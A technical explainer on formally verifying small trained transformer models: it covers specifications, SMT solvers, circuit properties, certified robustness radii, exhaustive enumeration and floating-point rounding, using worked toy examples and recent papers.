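# Formal verification of properties in small trained transformer models

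## Small transformers, finite tasks and what a proof is

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precise specification. Engineers apply it to processors, cryptographic software and railway signalling. Researchers began applying it to neural networks more recently, and most of the proofs about transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, concern very small ones. These often have a few thousand learned numbers and are trained on a puzzle with a finite list of possible inputs. For such a model, a researcher can hope to prove that it answers every input correctly, or that a certain part of it has no effect on its answers.

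A transformer isn't needed to find the largest of four numbers, but whether such a model is right has a definite answer, so it is easy to see when a method of proof fails.

Much of the work uses one of four tasks. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) trains a model to choose the closing quotation mark, single or double, that matches the opening one, over 128 possible inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), the model must find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, which gives 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses addition modulo 59, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 58 and keeping the remainder after division by 59. This task has 59² = 3,481 inputs. The networks in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) learn to compose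 permutations. Given two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, they must name the single rearrangement with the same effect as applying one and then the other, which gives 120² = 14,400 input pairs.

Each task has a *reference program*, a few lines of ordinary code that give the right answer for every input. The *domain* of a claim is the set of inputs over which someone states and proves it. A request to write a letter has neither, because no program computes the correct letter and nobody can list the possible requests.

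### One input, step by step

When the largest-of-four model receives the input 12, 50, 7, 31, each number is a *token*, one of 64 in the model's vocabulary. The model contains a table *E* with a row of 32 learned numbers for each token, and a table *P* with a row of 32 learned numbers for each position. At each position, the model adds the token's row of *E* to the position's row of *P* to get a vector. This step is the *embedding*. The four resulting vectors are the first state of the *residual stream*, the running vector at each position to which every later layer adds its output.

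Attention then moves information between positions. An *attention head* multiplies each vector by a learned matrix *Q* to get a query and by a learned matrix *K* to get a key. The attention score between two positions is the product of the query at one and the key at the other, divided by √32. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The answer comes from the last position, which draws on all four.

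In the models that Gross and colleagues trained, a token's attention score rises by 1.236 on average for each unit by which the token is larger, almost regardless of the query. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so each unit multiplies the attention weight by about 3.4. Since 50 is nineteen units larger than 31, the position holding 50 gets more than ten billion times the weight of the one holding 31, which is practically all of it.

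The head also passes every vector through two more learned matrices, *V* and *O*, to produce the values, adds the values up according to the weights, and adds the sum to the residual stream. A last matrix *U* converts the final vector into 64 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*, and the token with the highest logit is the model's answer. With *x* marking which token stands at each position, the whole computation is:

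$$h^{(0)} = xE + P$$

$$h^{(1)} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{h^{(0)}QK^{\top}h^{(0)\top}}{\sqrt{32}}\right)h^{(0)}VO + h^{(0)}$$

$$\text{logits} = h^{(1)}_{\text{last}}\,U$$

The tables and matrices hold 8,320 numbers between them. Training sets their values, and nobody chooses them by hand.

This model lacks a layer of neurons, or *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron), which most transformers have, including the modular addition models. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the residual stream at a single position and applies a nonlinear function. In the modular addition models this is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The results are multiplied by a second matrix and added back to the stream. If *r* is the stream after attention, the layer turns it into $r + W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}\,r)$. Without the ReLU, the two matrices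 could be replaced by a single matrix. The model that Yip and colleagues examined most closely has 512 neurons.

Larger transformers repeat the pattern. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) describes a model as a stack of blocks, each of which adds an attention output to the stream and then an MLP output. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that researchers still use as a test case, has twelve blocks of twelve heads. Such models usually also rescale the stream at each block, a step called normalisation that involves division and a square root. Normalisation makes a model much harder for a solver to analyse, though it changes little for a human reader.

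### Circuits and ablation

Because layers add to a shared stream, a researcher can remove one contribution and run the rest. The network can be viewed as a graph whose nodes are components (heads, neurons, whole layers) and whose *edges* are the routes by which one component's output reaches another. A *circuit* is a subset of this graph hypothesised to produce some behaviour. Researchers test the hypothesis by *ablation*, which means replacing the output of everything outside the circuit with zero or with its average, and check whether the behaviour survives.

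Gross and colleagues tested whether their models depend on the order of the four numbers by setting to zero the part of the attention scores that comes from the key's position. Average accuracy over 151 models went from 0.9992 to 0.9993, so that part seems to do nothing useful. This fits the task, since the largest of four numbers is the same in any order.

The result of an ablation depends on the value that replaces the component's output. A component may never output zero in normal operation, in which case setting it to zero puts the network in a state that never occurred in training. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) repeats this objection from earlier work and adds that a circuit that matches the model on a finite set of sampled inputs or replacement values can stop matching after a small change to either. A claim that a head matters is therefore incomplete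 unless it specifies the replacement value and the domain.

### What a solver does

A specification pairs a condition on inputs with a condition on outputs, such as "for every four numbers from 0 to 63, the highest logit belongs to the largest." Hadad and colleagues give the verification problem in its usual, negative form: given a network, a condition on the input and a description of *bad* outputs, does any input satisfy the condition and produce a bad output? The property holds throughout the domain if no such input exists. Any such input is a *counterexample*, and one is enough to disprove the property.

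The tool for questions of this form is an *SMT solver* (for "satisfiability modulo theories"), a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. Take a toy network with one input *x* and output ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), and the claim that the output never exceeds 1 when *x* lies between −1 and 1. The solver is given the negation of the claim, that some *x* in this range has an output greater than 1. It can split the problem by the sign of *x*. If *x* is zero or more, the output equals *x*, so *x* would have to be greater than 1. If *x* is negative, the output equals −*x*, so *x* would have to be less than −1. Both are outside the range, so the constraints have no solution, and checking two cases has proved the claim for infinitely many inputs. If the claimed bound were 0.9 instead of 1, the solver would return a counterexample such as *x* = 0.95.

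Splitting into cases works because ReLU is piecewise linear, but every neuron can double the number of cases. Attention is harder to verify because an attention score multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and softmax adds exponentials, so the constraints are no longer linear.

Many verifiers therefore avoid the split and compute ranges. In the toy network, ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*) each lie between 0 and 1, so the output is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the claim, so the verifier returns "unknown". Such a verifier is *sound*, meaning it never declares a false property proved, but not *complete*, meaning it does not settle every case. An "unknown" result is not evidence against the network. On one retrained version of his small model, Somani got "unknown" for 64 of the 128 inputs in each task, and found no disturbance that changed an answer.

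In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) derive formulas for heads in a model's first layer which guarantee that the most heavily weighted position stays the same under small disturbances of the input. For deeper layers, their working pipeline uses an error estimate from samples, enlarged by a factor of 1.5 or 2. That margin may well be generous, and a search over 450 cases found no counterexample. They describe all their certificates as sound, but the ones for deeper layers are strong evidence rather than proof, because they depend on a sampled estimate.

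### Ten thousand successes

Suppose the model is correct on all 10,000 inputs drawn at random from the largest-of-four domain. The standard statistical conclusion, with 95% confidence, is that it fails on fewer than about 3 inputs in 10,000, which still allows about 5,000 failures in a domain of 16.8 million. A model with exactly 1,000 failing inputs would pass the test more often than not. The result is excellent if future inputs are also random, but it gives little assurance if someone is searching for inputs that fail.

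A proof that no input in the domain fails leaves no untested cases, as random testing can. For the smaller tasks, it also takes little compute, because running the model on every input is itself a proof. Ten thousand random draws from the 3,481 addition problems would miss about 200 of them, while running each problem once would miss none and take about a third as many runs. Solvers become useful when there are too many inputs to run, or when the cases cannot be listed at all, as in a claim about every small disturbance of an internal vector. Gross and colleagues chose sequences of four numbers for the largest-number task because four was the longest length they could feasibly check by running every input. A fifth number would take the domain past a billion inputs.

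Somani proposed a short program as an explanation of a quote-tracking circuit. The program agreed with the circuit on 100% of the examples used to fit it, but a solver then found a three-symbol input (an exclamation mark, a double quote, an exclamation mark) for which the program output a double quote and the circuit output a single quote.

Not everyone thinks proof is the right target for networks of any size. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, the Alignment Research Center argues for explanations that assume randomness wherever nobody has found structure, much as one might guess that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. Such conclusions are open to revision. A proof has to allow for the worst case in whatever it leaves unexplained, and Gross and colleagues found that these worst-case assumptions compound from component to component until the guarantee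 can become worthless. This is a large part of why the models in this field are small.

### How two lines of work met

Solver-based checking of neural networks goes back to at least 2017, when Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues presented Reluplex, an SMT solver for ReLU networks. Researchers in the field that followed hold an annual competition and mostly prove properties of outputs, such as that a slightly altered image keeps its label. Mechanistic interpretability, the reverse engineering of trained networks into algorithms that people can follow, developed separately and relied on examples and ablations. It has become good at small cases. In November 2025, for example, a team at OpenAI reported in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that training a model with most of its connections at zero gives circuits that are often simple enough to draw on a whiteboard.

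Gross and colleagues combined the two in 2024 by using a reverse-engineered account of a model to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. In February 2026, Hadad, Katz and Bassan used a modern verifier to find circuits that provably agree with the full network over continuous regions, though their experiments were on image networks, not transformers. Somani's paper, which appeared in May 2026 and was revised in July, uses a solver to check four properties of transformer circuits: agreement with a reference program, invariance to irrelevant changes, the necessity of each edge, and stability under small disturbances. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), the 2024 accuracy proofs and the February circuits both remain limited to small models. In September 2026, the two papers from the Technical University of Munich, by Ladner and Althoff and by Zhang and colleagues, extended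 certificates to parts of GPT-2 and other pretrained models.

These sources differ in standing. Gross and colleagues tested their proofs on 151 models of the main task and 604 further ones, and released their code. The follow-up on modular addition extends the method, but it is by four of the same people, so it is not an independent check. Somani's paper is a single-author preprint by an independent researcher, who acknowledges drafting the text with the help of GPT-5.6 Pro and takes responsibility for the content. His published code and per-input records make checking possible, but as of early October 2026 no independent review or replication appears to exist, so his numbers are self-reported.

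## Stating the claim to be proved

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a paper from OpenAI, describes a circuit that closes quotation marks in Python code. The first MLP layer produces two signals, one that is positive on any opening quote and one that is positive on a double quote and negative on a single quote. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines which closing quote gets the higher score. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges and does the task almost perfectly.

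"This circuit closes quotes" is a fair summary of that finding, but it is too vague to prove because it doesn't specify which strings it covers, which tokens the circuit chooses among, or how often the circuit must be right. The team's standard target for a circuit was an average loss of 0.15 on the task, where the loss on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the right token. A wrong answer has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, because the right token's probability is then at most one half. A circuit could therefore meet the target and still be wrong on about a fifth of the examples.

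### Domain, candidates and reference program

A claim that someone can prove starts with three declarations. An example small enough to work by hand shows what they do.

The domain *D* contains the 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 strings made of an opening quote, `'` or `"`, followed by two letters, each `a` or `b`. The *candidate tokens* *T* are the two quotation marks. The reference program *P* returns the first symbol of the string, which is always the correct closing quote.

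The circuit is a single attention head at the last position. It puts a weight of 0.8 on the opener and 0.1 on each letter. (A real head would compute these weights with softmax, but here they are fixed.) The values it adds up are +1 for `'`, −1 for `"`, 0 for `a` and 0.5 for `b`. The weighted sum is the *final residual* *r*, the state of the residual stream just before the model turns it into logits. In a real model *r* is a vector, and here it is one number. The logit of `'` is *r* and the logit of `"` is −*r*. For the string `"ab`,

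$$r = 0.8\times(-1) + 0.1\times 0 + 0.1\times 0.5 = -0.75,$$

so `"` gets a logit of 0.75, `'` gets −0.75, and the circuit chooses `"`.

The choice among the candidates is the *projected decision*. If $F_t(x)$ is the logit that a model or circuit *F* gives to token *t* on input *x*, then

$$d_T(F,x) = \arg\max_{t\in T} F_t(x).$$

The formula needs a rule for ties. Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, choose the tied output with the lower index, so that every input has exactly one answer. In the example, ties go to `'`.

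Choosing the domain takes care. The OpenAI team also examined a circuit that determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It measures nesting depth by averaging a signal over all the text so far, so the signal weakens as the list gets longer, and the model's completion is wrong on long lists. A claim about "nested lists" would therefore be false for this model, though one about lists up to a stated length might be true. A domain can also be smaller than it looks. Somani's pilot data for a GPT-2-sized model had 128 rows but only 16 different prompts, each repeated eight times. He discarded it as evidence of generalisation and built later domains from unique prompts.

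### Four properties

Somani states four properties of a circuit. The circuit $C_E$ keeps the edges in the set *E* and sets every other contribution to zero. In the example, *E* contains only the edge from the head to the logits. The whole behaviour of the example fits in a small table.

| String | Final residual *r* | Decision | Decision without the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| `'aa` | 0.80 | `'` | `'` |
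| `'ab`, `'ba` | 0.85 | `'` | `'` |
| `'bb` | 0.90 | `'` | `'` |
| `"aa` | −0.80 | `"` | `'` |
| `"ab`, `"ba` | −0.75 | `"` | `'` |
| `"bb` | −0.70 | `"` | `'` |

*Equivalence* means that the circuit and the reference program agree everywhere in the domain:

$$\forall x\in D:\quad d_T(C_E,x)=P(x).$$

The decision column matches the opener in all eight cases, so the property holds.

Eleftheriadis and colleagues list other definitions of equivalence between two networks. Strict equivalence requires identical output numbers on every input. Approximate equivalence lets the numbers differ by less than a stated amount, but it is not transitive: if *A* is within 0.1 of *B* and *B* is within 0.1 of *C*, then *A* and *C* may be almost 0.2 apart. Agreement on decisions is transitive, which is useful when a proof goes through an intermediate model.

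*Invariance* means that a change which should not matter doesn't matter. Someone declares a relation *R* between inputs, and the circuit must give related inputs the same answer:

$$\forall x,x'\in D:\quad R(x,x')\Rightarrow d_T(C_E,x)=d_T(C_E,x').$$

Let *R* relate any two strings with the same opener. Each of the two openers has four strings, which make six pairs, so there are twelve pairs to compare, and all of them agree.

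That result was certain in advance, because equivalence implies invariance if *R* only relates inputs for which *P* gives the same answer. The model's decisions on two related inputs then both equal the same value of *P*. A separate proof of invariance is useful when the equivalence proof has failed, or when there is no reference program but people still know what the answer shouldn't depend on.

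*Edge necessity* means that every edge in the circuit makes a difference to at least one answer:

$$\forall e\in E\ \ \exists x\in D:\quad d_T(C_E,x)\neq d_T(C_{E\setminus\{e\}},x).$$

Equivalence and invariance are claims about all inputs, so one counterexample refutes them. Necessity claims that for each edge there exists an input on which removing that edge changes the answer. One such input per edge, called a *witness*, is enough to prove the property. Refuting it requires showing that removing some edge changes no answer anywhere in the domain.

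With the head's contribution set to zero, *r* is 0 for every string, the logits tie, and the decision is always `'`. The answer changes for the four strings that open with `"`, so there are four witnesses. The property treats an edge with one witness the same as an edge with hundreds. It also doesn't guarantee that the circuit is as small as possible, since removing several edges together can leave every answer unchanged even if removing any one of them alone would change an answer.

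The number of witnesses depends on the ablation. Replacing the head's output with its average over the eight strings, 0.05, yields `'` for every string and the same four witnesses, this time without a tie. Replacing it with the head's output from a string with the opposite opener changes all eight answers, while using its output from another string with the same opener changes none. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that scores for published language-model circuits are also sensitive to the choice of ablation. They describe an ablation by six choices, including the replacement value, the token positions, and whether it acts on a node or an edge. No two of the seven earlier works they compared had made the same six choices. Somani's definition always uses zero as the replacement value.

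*Robustness of the final residual* means that small disturbances of *r* leave the decision alone:

$$G_T(r_E(x)+\eta)=d_T(C_E,x)\quad\text{for every } x\in D \text{ and every } \eta \text{ with } \max_i|\eta_i|\le\epsilon.$$

Here $r_E(x)$ is the circuit's final residual on input *x*, $G_T$ is the projected decision computed from a final residual, and $\eta_i$ is coordinate *i* of the disturbance *η*. Each coordinate may move by up to *ε* in either direction, independently of the others. Of the four properties, only this one has infinitely many cases for each input.

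### The exact certified radius

If the last step of the model is linear, a short calculation gives the exact size of disturbance that an answer can withstand. Let $u_t$ be the output vector of token *t*, which is its column in the matrix *U*, and let $c_t$ be a constant, which many models leave out. The logit of *t* is

$$\ell_t(r)=u_t\cdot r+c_t.$$

Suppose the circuit chooses token *y* on input *x*. Its margin over a competitor *t* is $m_{y,t}(x)=\ell_y(r)-\ell_t(r)$, where *r* is the final residual on *x*. Adding a disturbance *η* to *r* changes this margin by $w\cdot\eta$, where $w=u_y-u_t$. Coordinate *i* contributes $w_i\eta_i$ to the change. Since $\eta_i$ lies between −*ε* and *ε*, that contribution is never lower than $-\epsilon|w_i|$, and so

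$$w\cdot\eta\ \ge\ -\epsilon\sum_i|w_i| = -\epsilon\|w\|_1.$$

The sum of absolute values, $\|w\|_1$, is the L1 norm of *w*. An adversary can reach this lower limit by choosing $\eta_i=-\epsilon$ wherever $w_i$ is positive and $\eta_i=+\epsilon$ wherever it is negative. The bound is therefore exact. The margin stays positive under every allowed disturbance if and only if $m_{y,t}(x)>\epsilon\|u_y-u_t\|_1$. The same must hold for every competitor, so the certified radius is

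$$\rho(x)=\min_{t\in T,\ t\neq y}\ \frac{\text{margin over } t}{\text{L1 norm of } u_y-u_t}.$$

No disturbance smaller than *ρ* changes the answer. Some disturbance of size *ρ* produces a tie, and at any larger size some disturbance changes the answer. A competitor with the same output vector as *y* can never overtake *y*, and Somani gives it an infinite radius by convention.

In the eight-string example, the output vectors are the single numbers 1 and −1, which differ by 2, and the margin is 2|*r*|, so the radius is 2|*r*|/2 = |*r*|. The smallest radius is 0.7, for `"bb`. A shift of exactly 0.7 brings that string to a tie, and ties go to `'`, so robustness holds over the whole domain for every *ε* below 0.7 and fails at 0.7.

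A certified radius is meaningful only with respect to a norm, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats both as part of the robustness specification. The same network and input can have a different radius under each norm. For example, let the output difference be *w* = (3, −4) and the margin be 7. If the limit applies to each coordinate separately, the radius is 7/(3 + 4) = 1. If the limit is on the Euclidean length of the disturbance, the radius is 7/√(3² + 4²) = 1.4. If the limit is on the sum of the absolute changes, the adversary does best to change only the second coordinate, and the radius is 7/4 = 1.75.

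The number of coordinates also matters. GPT-2 small has 768, so if the entries of *w* had an average size of 0.1, a disturbance of only 0.01 per coordinate could reduce the margin by 0.01 × 768 × 0.1 ≈ 0.77.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved the general version. For a linear classifier, the radius is the margin divided by the dual norm of *w*, which is the L1 norm when the disturbance is measured by its largest coordinate. For a nonlinear classifier, they replace *w* with the largest gradient of the difference between the two outputs anywhere in a ball around the input. The resulting radius is safe but can be smaller than the true one, and computing it requires a bound on that gradient. This explains why Somani puts the disturbance at the final residual. In a model without a final normalisation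 step, everything after that point is linear, so computing the radius takes one division per competitor.

### One wrong string

Now change the value for `b` from 0.5 to 5 and leave everything else alone. The head still puts 80% of its weight on the opener, so a plot of its attention looks the same as before. But each `b` now adds 0.5 to *r*. For `"ab` and `"ba`, *r* is −0.3 and the answer is still right. For `"bb`,

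$$r=-0.8+0.5+0.5=0.2,$$

and the circuit closes a double quote with a single one. The other seven strings come out right.

Equivalence is now false, with `"bb` as the counterexample. Invariance is also false, because `"bb` gets a different answer from the three other strings with the same opener. Edge necessity still holds, with three witnesses instead of four. Robustness still holds for any *ε* below 0.2. It requires the decision to stay the same, whether or not it is right, and the wrong answer on `"bb` is stable with a radius of 0.2. A circuit can therefore satisfy two of the four properties while giving a wrong answer. The radii are little evidence of correctness unless equivalence is proved separately.

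If `b` has value *v*, the string `"bb` gives *r* = −0.8 + 0.2*v*, which is negative when *v* is below 4. Failure begins at *v* = 4, where the logits tie and the tie rule gives the wrong answer.

### True claims with little content

A correct proof can still establish a claim of little value. The weakness is usually in one of the declarations, which readers are less likely to examine than the proof.

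The claim depends on which tokens count as candidates. If a comma with a fixed logit of 5 is added to the example's vocabulary, it beats both quotes on every string, so the model's actual answer is a comma all eight times. All four properties still hold exactly as before, because the projected decision ignores the comma. Somani acknowledges this and doesn't claim equivalence over the full vocabulary. The tasks in the OpenAI work are likewise forced choices between two completions. With two candidates and equally many inputs of each kind, a circuit that always gives the same answer is right half the time. For a model that will write text freely, the natural claim would be that the right quote beats every other token, which is harder to satisfy.

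A relation can be so easy to respect that a faulty circuit passes. Suppose *R* relates two strings when one is the other with its letters swapped, as with `"ab` and `"ba`. The faulty circuit passes because the head gives both letters the same weight, so their order can't affect the sum. Its failure on `"bb` goes undetected because that string is related only to itself. If *R* relates every input only to itself, every circuit passes. A circuit that always answers `'` passes under any relation.

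The scope of a robustness claim also depends on where the disturbance occurs. People usually take "robust" to mean that small changes to the input don't matter, but this property concerns changes to *r*, near the end of the computation. Suppose a slight change to the embeddings moved the head's attention on `"bb` so that the opener got 0.1 and each letter 0.45. With the value for `b` still at 0.5, *r* would go from −0.7 to 0.35 and the answer would change. The certificate of 0.7 would remain true, because *r* moved by 1.05, which is more than the certificate covers. A small disturbance early in a network can become a large one by the end, and the radius doesn't measure that growth.

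Finally, someone can make a false claim true by shrinking its domain. The faulty circuit is correct on every string except `"bb`, so it can be proved correct on the domain of the other seven strings. This proof is legitimate as long as the domain is stated, but shortening the result to "verified to close quotes" is misleading.

### Task circuits and faithful circuits

All of these properties concern the circuit. None of them mentions the full model *M* that it came from. Somani writes the link between them as a separate condition:

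$$\forall x\in D:\quad d_T(C_E,x)=d_T(M,x).$$

A circuit that satisfies this condition is *faithful* to the model's decisions on the domain. A circuit optimised only to match the reference program is a *task circuit*, and it might not be the mechanism the model uses.

Suppose the head with its original values is part of a larger model, and the rest of that model adds 1 to *r* whenever the string ends in `b`. The full model then gets `"ab` and `"bb` wrong, with *r* at 0.25 and 0.3. The head alone is still right on all eight strings and its equivalence proof is valid, but that proof does not show that the model closes quotes correctly. If a model is right on the whole domain, a circuit agrees with the model exactly when it agrees with the program. If the model is wrong on even one input, no circuit can agree with both, and a researcher has to decide which agreement to prove.

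Agreement on decisions is also a fairly weak form of faithfulness. In a GPT-2-sized model, Somani removed two attention heads that his extracted quote-closing circuit used, and the rest of the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of 1,280 prompts. The model evidently had another route to the same answer. A circuit containing those heads can agree with the model on every prompt and still omit that route.

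Hadad and colleagues compare outputs instead of decisions. They fix the activations outside the circuit at some value *α* and require

$$\forall z\in Z:\quad \|f_C(z\mid\overline{C}=\alpha)-f_G(z)\|_p\le\delta,$$

where $f_C$ and $f_G$ are the outputs of the circuit and the full network, $\overline{C}$ is everything outside the circuit, and *Z* is a union of small balls around chosen inputs. Every output has to match to within the tolerance *δ*, and it has to do so throughout a continuous region. If *δ* limits the difference in each logit, the circuit and the network are sure to agree on the answer wherever the network's margin is greater than 2*δ*, since the chosen logit can fall by *δ* while its competitor rises by *δ*. A second definition lets the outside activations take any value that the network could produce on inputs from *Z*, so that the result doesn't depend on one choice of replacement.

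A network can match a program's outputs perfectly without following the same steps. In *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, Lu, Schmidt and Zhao (2026) note that training can favour shortcuts that give correct outputs without the intended algorithm, so they test for the algorithm separately. Their two-layer transformer adds one to a binary number. A reference program does this in three operations: fetch a bit, work out whether a carry reaches it, and combine the two. For each operation, they look for a part of the network's internal state that represents its result. They copy that part from a run on one input into a run on another and check whether the output changes as it would in the program. The output changed as expected in 98%, 96% and 97% of cases for the three operations, where chance is 50%, and controls with a wrong program stayed at chance. This is good evidence about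 the steps, but it covers only the tested pairs, not a whole domain as a proof would.

### Every input, or most inputs

The four properties are all-or-nothing. Most people who evaluate models use averages, and it is possible to prove things about averages too. Gross and colleagues prove claims of the form "the expected score is at least *β*". With accuracy as the score and every input equally likely, the claim is

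$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbf{1}[M(x)=P(x)]\ \ge\ \beta,$$

where *M*(*x*) is the model's answer and the bracketed term counts 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The faulty quote circuit has an accuracy of exactly 7/8. "Accuracy is at least 80%" is a true and provable claim about it, and "every input is right" is false.

On a finite domain of *N* equally likely inputs, a single mistake lowers the accuracy to 1 − 1/*N*, so proving a lower bound above that value also proves that the model is right on every input. For eight strings, a bound of 0.9 would be enough. For the 16,777,216 inputs of the largest-of-four task, the bound would have to be higher than 0.99999994. The models that Gross and colleagues trained have an average accuracy of 0.9992, which for a single model would mean about 13,000 wrong answers. It would be false to claim that such a model is right on every input,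 but someone could still prove a lower bound on its accuracy, often with far less computation than running every input.

An accuracy claim also needs a probability for each input, which the universal claim does not. If `"bb` appeared only once in a thousand strings, the faulty circuit would be 99.9% accurate with the same weights. *The endgame for mechanistic interpretability* argues for using universal claims over bounded domains in debugging, such as the claim that a pathway can never bypass a guard unless a specific internal condition holds. It treats SMT solvers and related formal methods as the only frameworks that make such claims precise. That is too strong for a domain like the eight strings, where a table with eight entries also makes the claim precise.

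## Checking every input by running the model

On a finite domain, the first method to consider is to run the model on every input and compare each answer with the reference program's. Gross and colleagues call this the brute-force proof and compare all their other proofs with it. For the largest-of-four task, a loop counts the sequences the model gets right and divides by 64⁴. The accompanying theorem states that the model's accuracy is at least the number the loop returns. Its proof takes one line, because the two quantities are equal by definition. The rest of the proof is the record of the run, which anyone can check by running the loop again.

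The argument requires a deterministic model. If the model sampled its answer from the softmax probabilities, one run per input would not show what the next run would give. Taking the highest logit as the answer removes this randomness. Parallel hardware can still add the same numbers in a different order on different runs, which can change the result.

### What it costs

With a vocabulary of *v* tokens and sequences of length *k*, there are $v^k$ inputs, so checking them all takes $v^k$ forward passes. Each extra number in the largest-number task multiplies the number of inputs by 64. The operation counts below are estimates by Gross and colleagues, except the one for length 8, which is interpolated between theirs. The times assume a processor that performs 100 billion operations a second.

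| Length | Inputs | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16,777,216 | 2⁴⁷ | 23 minutes |
| 5 | 1.07 billion | 2⁵⁴ | 2 days |
| 8 | 281 trillion | about 2⁷³ | about 3,000 years |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2⁸⁶ | 25 million years |

At length 20, the count reaches 2¹⁴⁸, which Gross and colleagues put at about 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3. They checked every input only at length 4. Their brute-force accuracies for longer sequences, such as 0.9990 at length 5, are unproven estimates from samples, so they turned to proofs that need less compute because they use knowledge of the weights.

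A large vocabulary is as much of an obstacle as a long sequence. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 2.5 billion possible inputs of length two. Anyone who wants to enumerate inputs to a language model has to choose a small list of prompts, and the resulting claim covers only those prompts.

### What a complete run settles

A complete run produces a table with one row of logits per input. Comparing the rows with the reference program's outputs shows whether the model and the program are equivalent. Grouping the rows by the declared relation shows whether the model is invariant, without running it again. Weighting the rows by the probability of each input gives the exact accuracy for any input distribution.

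Checking whether each edge is necessary takes one more pass over the inputs per edge, with that edge removed. Somani's small quote-closing circuit has three edges and 128 inputs, so four passes, or 512 runs, are enough. Somani accepts that enumeration is sufficient to establish equivalence on these tasks, and he sees the solver's result there mainly as a check that the circuit was extracted and encoded correctly. He lists edge witnesses as one of the things a solver adds, but enumeration also finds them at this size. Enumeration can also be used to determine whether a smaller circuit would suffice. His bracket circuit has six edges, so testing all 64 subsets of them on 128 inputs takes 8,192 runs.

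Checking every input is infeasible for continuous disturbances. Float32, the 32-bit number format in which many networks run, has about two billion values between −0.01 and 0.01, so a residual stream with 32 coordinates would have about 10²⁹⁸ combinations of them. In a model whose last step is linear, the formula for the certified radius avoids this search because it needs only the margins from one run per input. Enumeration can work when only one number varies, since float32 has about 4.3 billion values in total. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, used brute force to establish the correct verdicts for properties of single activation functions.

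Checking every input on a list also gives no information about inputs outside it. Somani's GPT-2-sized quote circuit is right on all 1,280 prompts in its domain, but a solver found a short synthetic input outside the domain on which it fails. The results don't explain how the model works either. A network that had memorised all 3,481 sums modulo 59 would pass the same test as one that had learned a method for adding.

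### A list can be shorter than it looks

Any defect in the list of inputs carries over to the claim. Somani's pilot set contained 16 prompts, each repeated eight times, so a score of "128 out of 128" would have made the evidence look eight times larger than it was. Uneven repetition would also distort an average by giving more weight to the prompts that appear most often.

The extracted circuits for quotes and brackets looked exact on the pilot set. Somani then repeated the search with 256 different prompts. The new bracket circuit was correct on all of those prompts but wrong on 9 of 256 fresh ones.

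Counting the distinct inputs catches simple duplication. If a rule generates the domain, the expected count is known, such as 64⁴ for four numbers from 0 to 63. A list built from templates has no expected count, and it can leave out an important case even if every prompt is distinct. For his later lists, Somani recorded the templates, the position of the opening quote mark and the prompt lengths, and he used equal numbers of single-quote and double-quote prompts in the final domain. These records let readers see what a list leaves out.

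### The program and its exact copy

Enumeration tests a program with particular weights, number format, software and machine. Somani's solver proofs are about an exported copy of the circuit in exact real or rational arithmetic. This copy and the running program can give different results, and he does not claim that they match bit for bit.

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant binary digits, so the computer rounds the result of each operation to fit. Float32 keeps 24 digits, and double precision keeps 53. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ to show how rounding can cause errors. Suppose this sum is the logit of token A, and token B has a logit of 0.5. In exact arithmetic, A gets 1 and wins. In float32, working from left to right, the computer first adds 1 to 2²⁴. The result, 16,777,217, needs 25 digits, so the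 computer rounds it to 16,777,216. Subtracting 2²⁴ then leaves 0, and B wins. Double precision gives 1, and so does float32 if the subtraction comes before the addition of 1. With the same weights and input, the winning token therefore depends on the precision and the order of summation.

Smaller numbers can also cause trouble. BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, keeps only 8 significant bits, so 256 + 1 − 256 comes to 0 instead of 1.

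Somani ran into this while preparing his GPT-2-sized model. He had *folded* some steps of the network together, which means combining two consecutive linear steps in advance, so that (*xA*)*B* becomes *x*(*AB*). The two forms are algebraically equal, but the computer rounds at different points. When he compared the logits before and after folding in BF16, they seemed to differ enough to suggest a mistake. He repeated the fold in double precision and the comparison in float32. The largest difference in any logit was then 6.58 × 10⁻⁵, and the top token was the same every time, so the fold was correct and BF16's low precision had caused the larger differences.

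### Connecting the two

Somani exported the GPT-2-sized quote circuit to exact arithmetic and compared its candidate logits with those from PyTorch, the software that runs the model. The largest difference was 1.11 × 10⁻⁸, so the answer can change only on inputs where the margin is at most twice that, or about 2 × 10⁻⁸. On a finite domain, one can measure the difference and the margin for every input, so this comparison can be complete for the machine that ran it.

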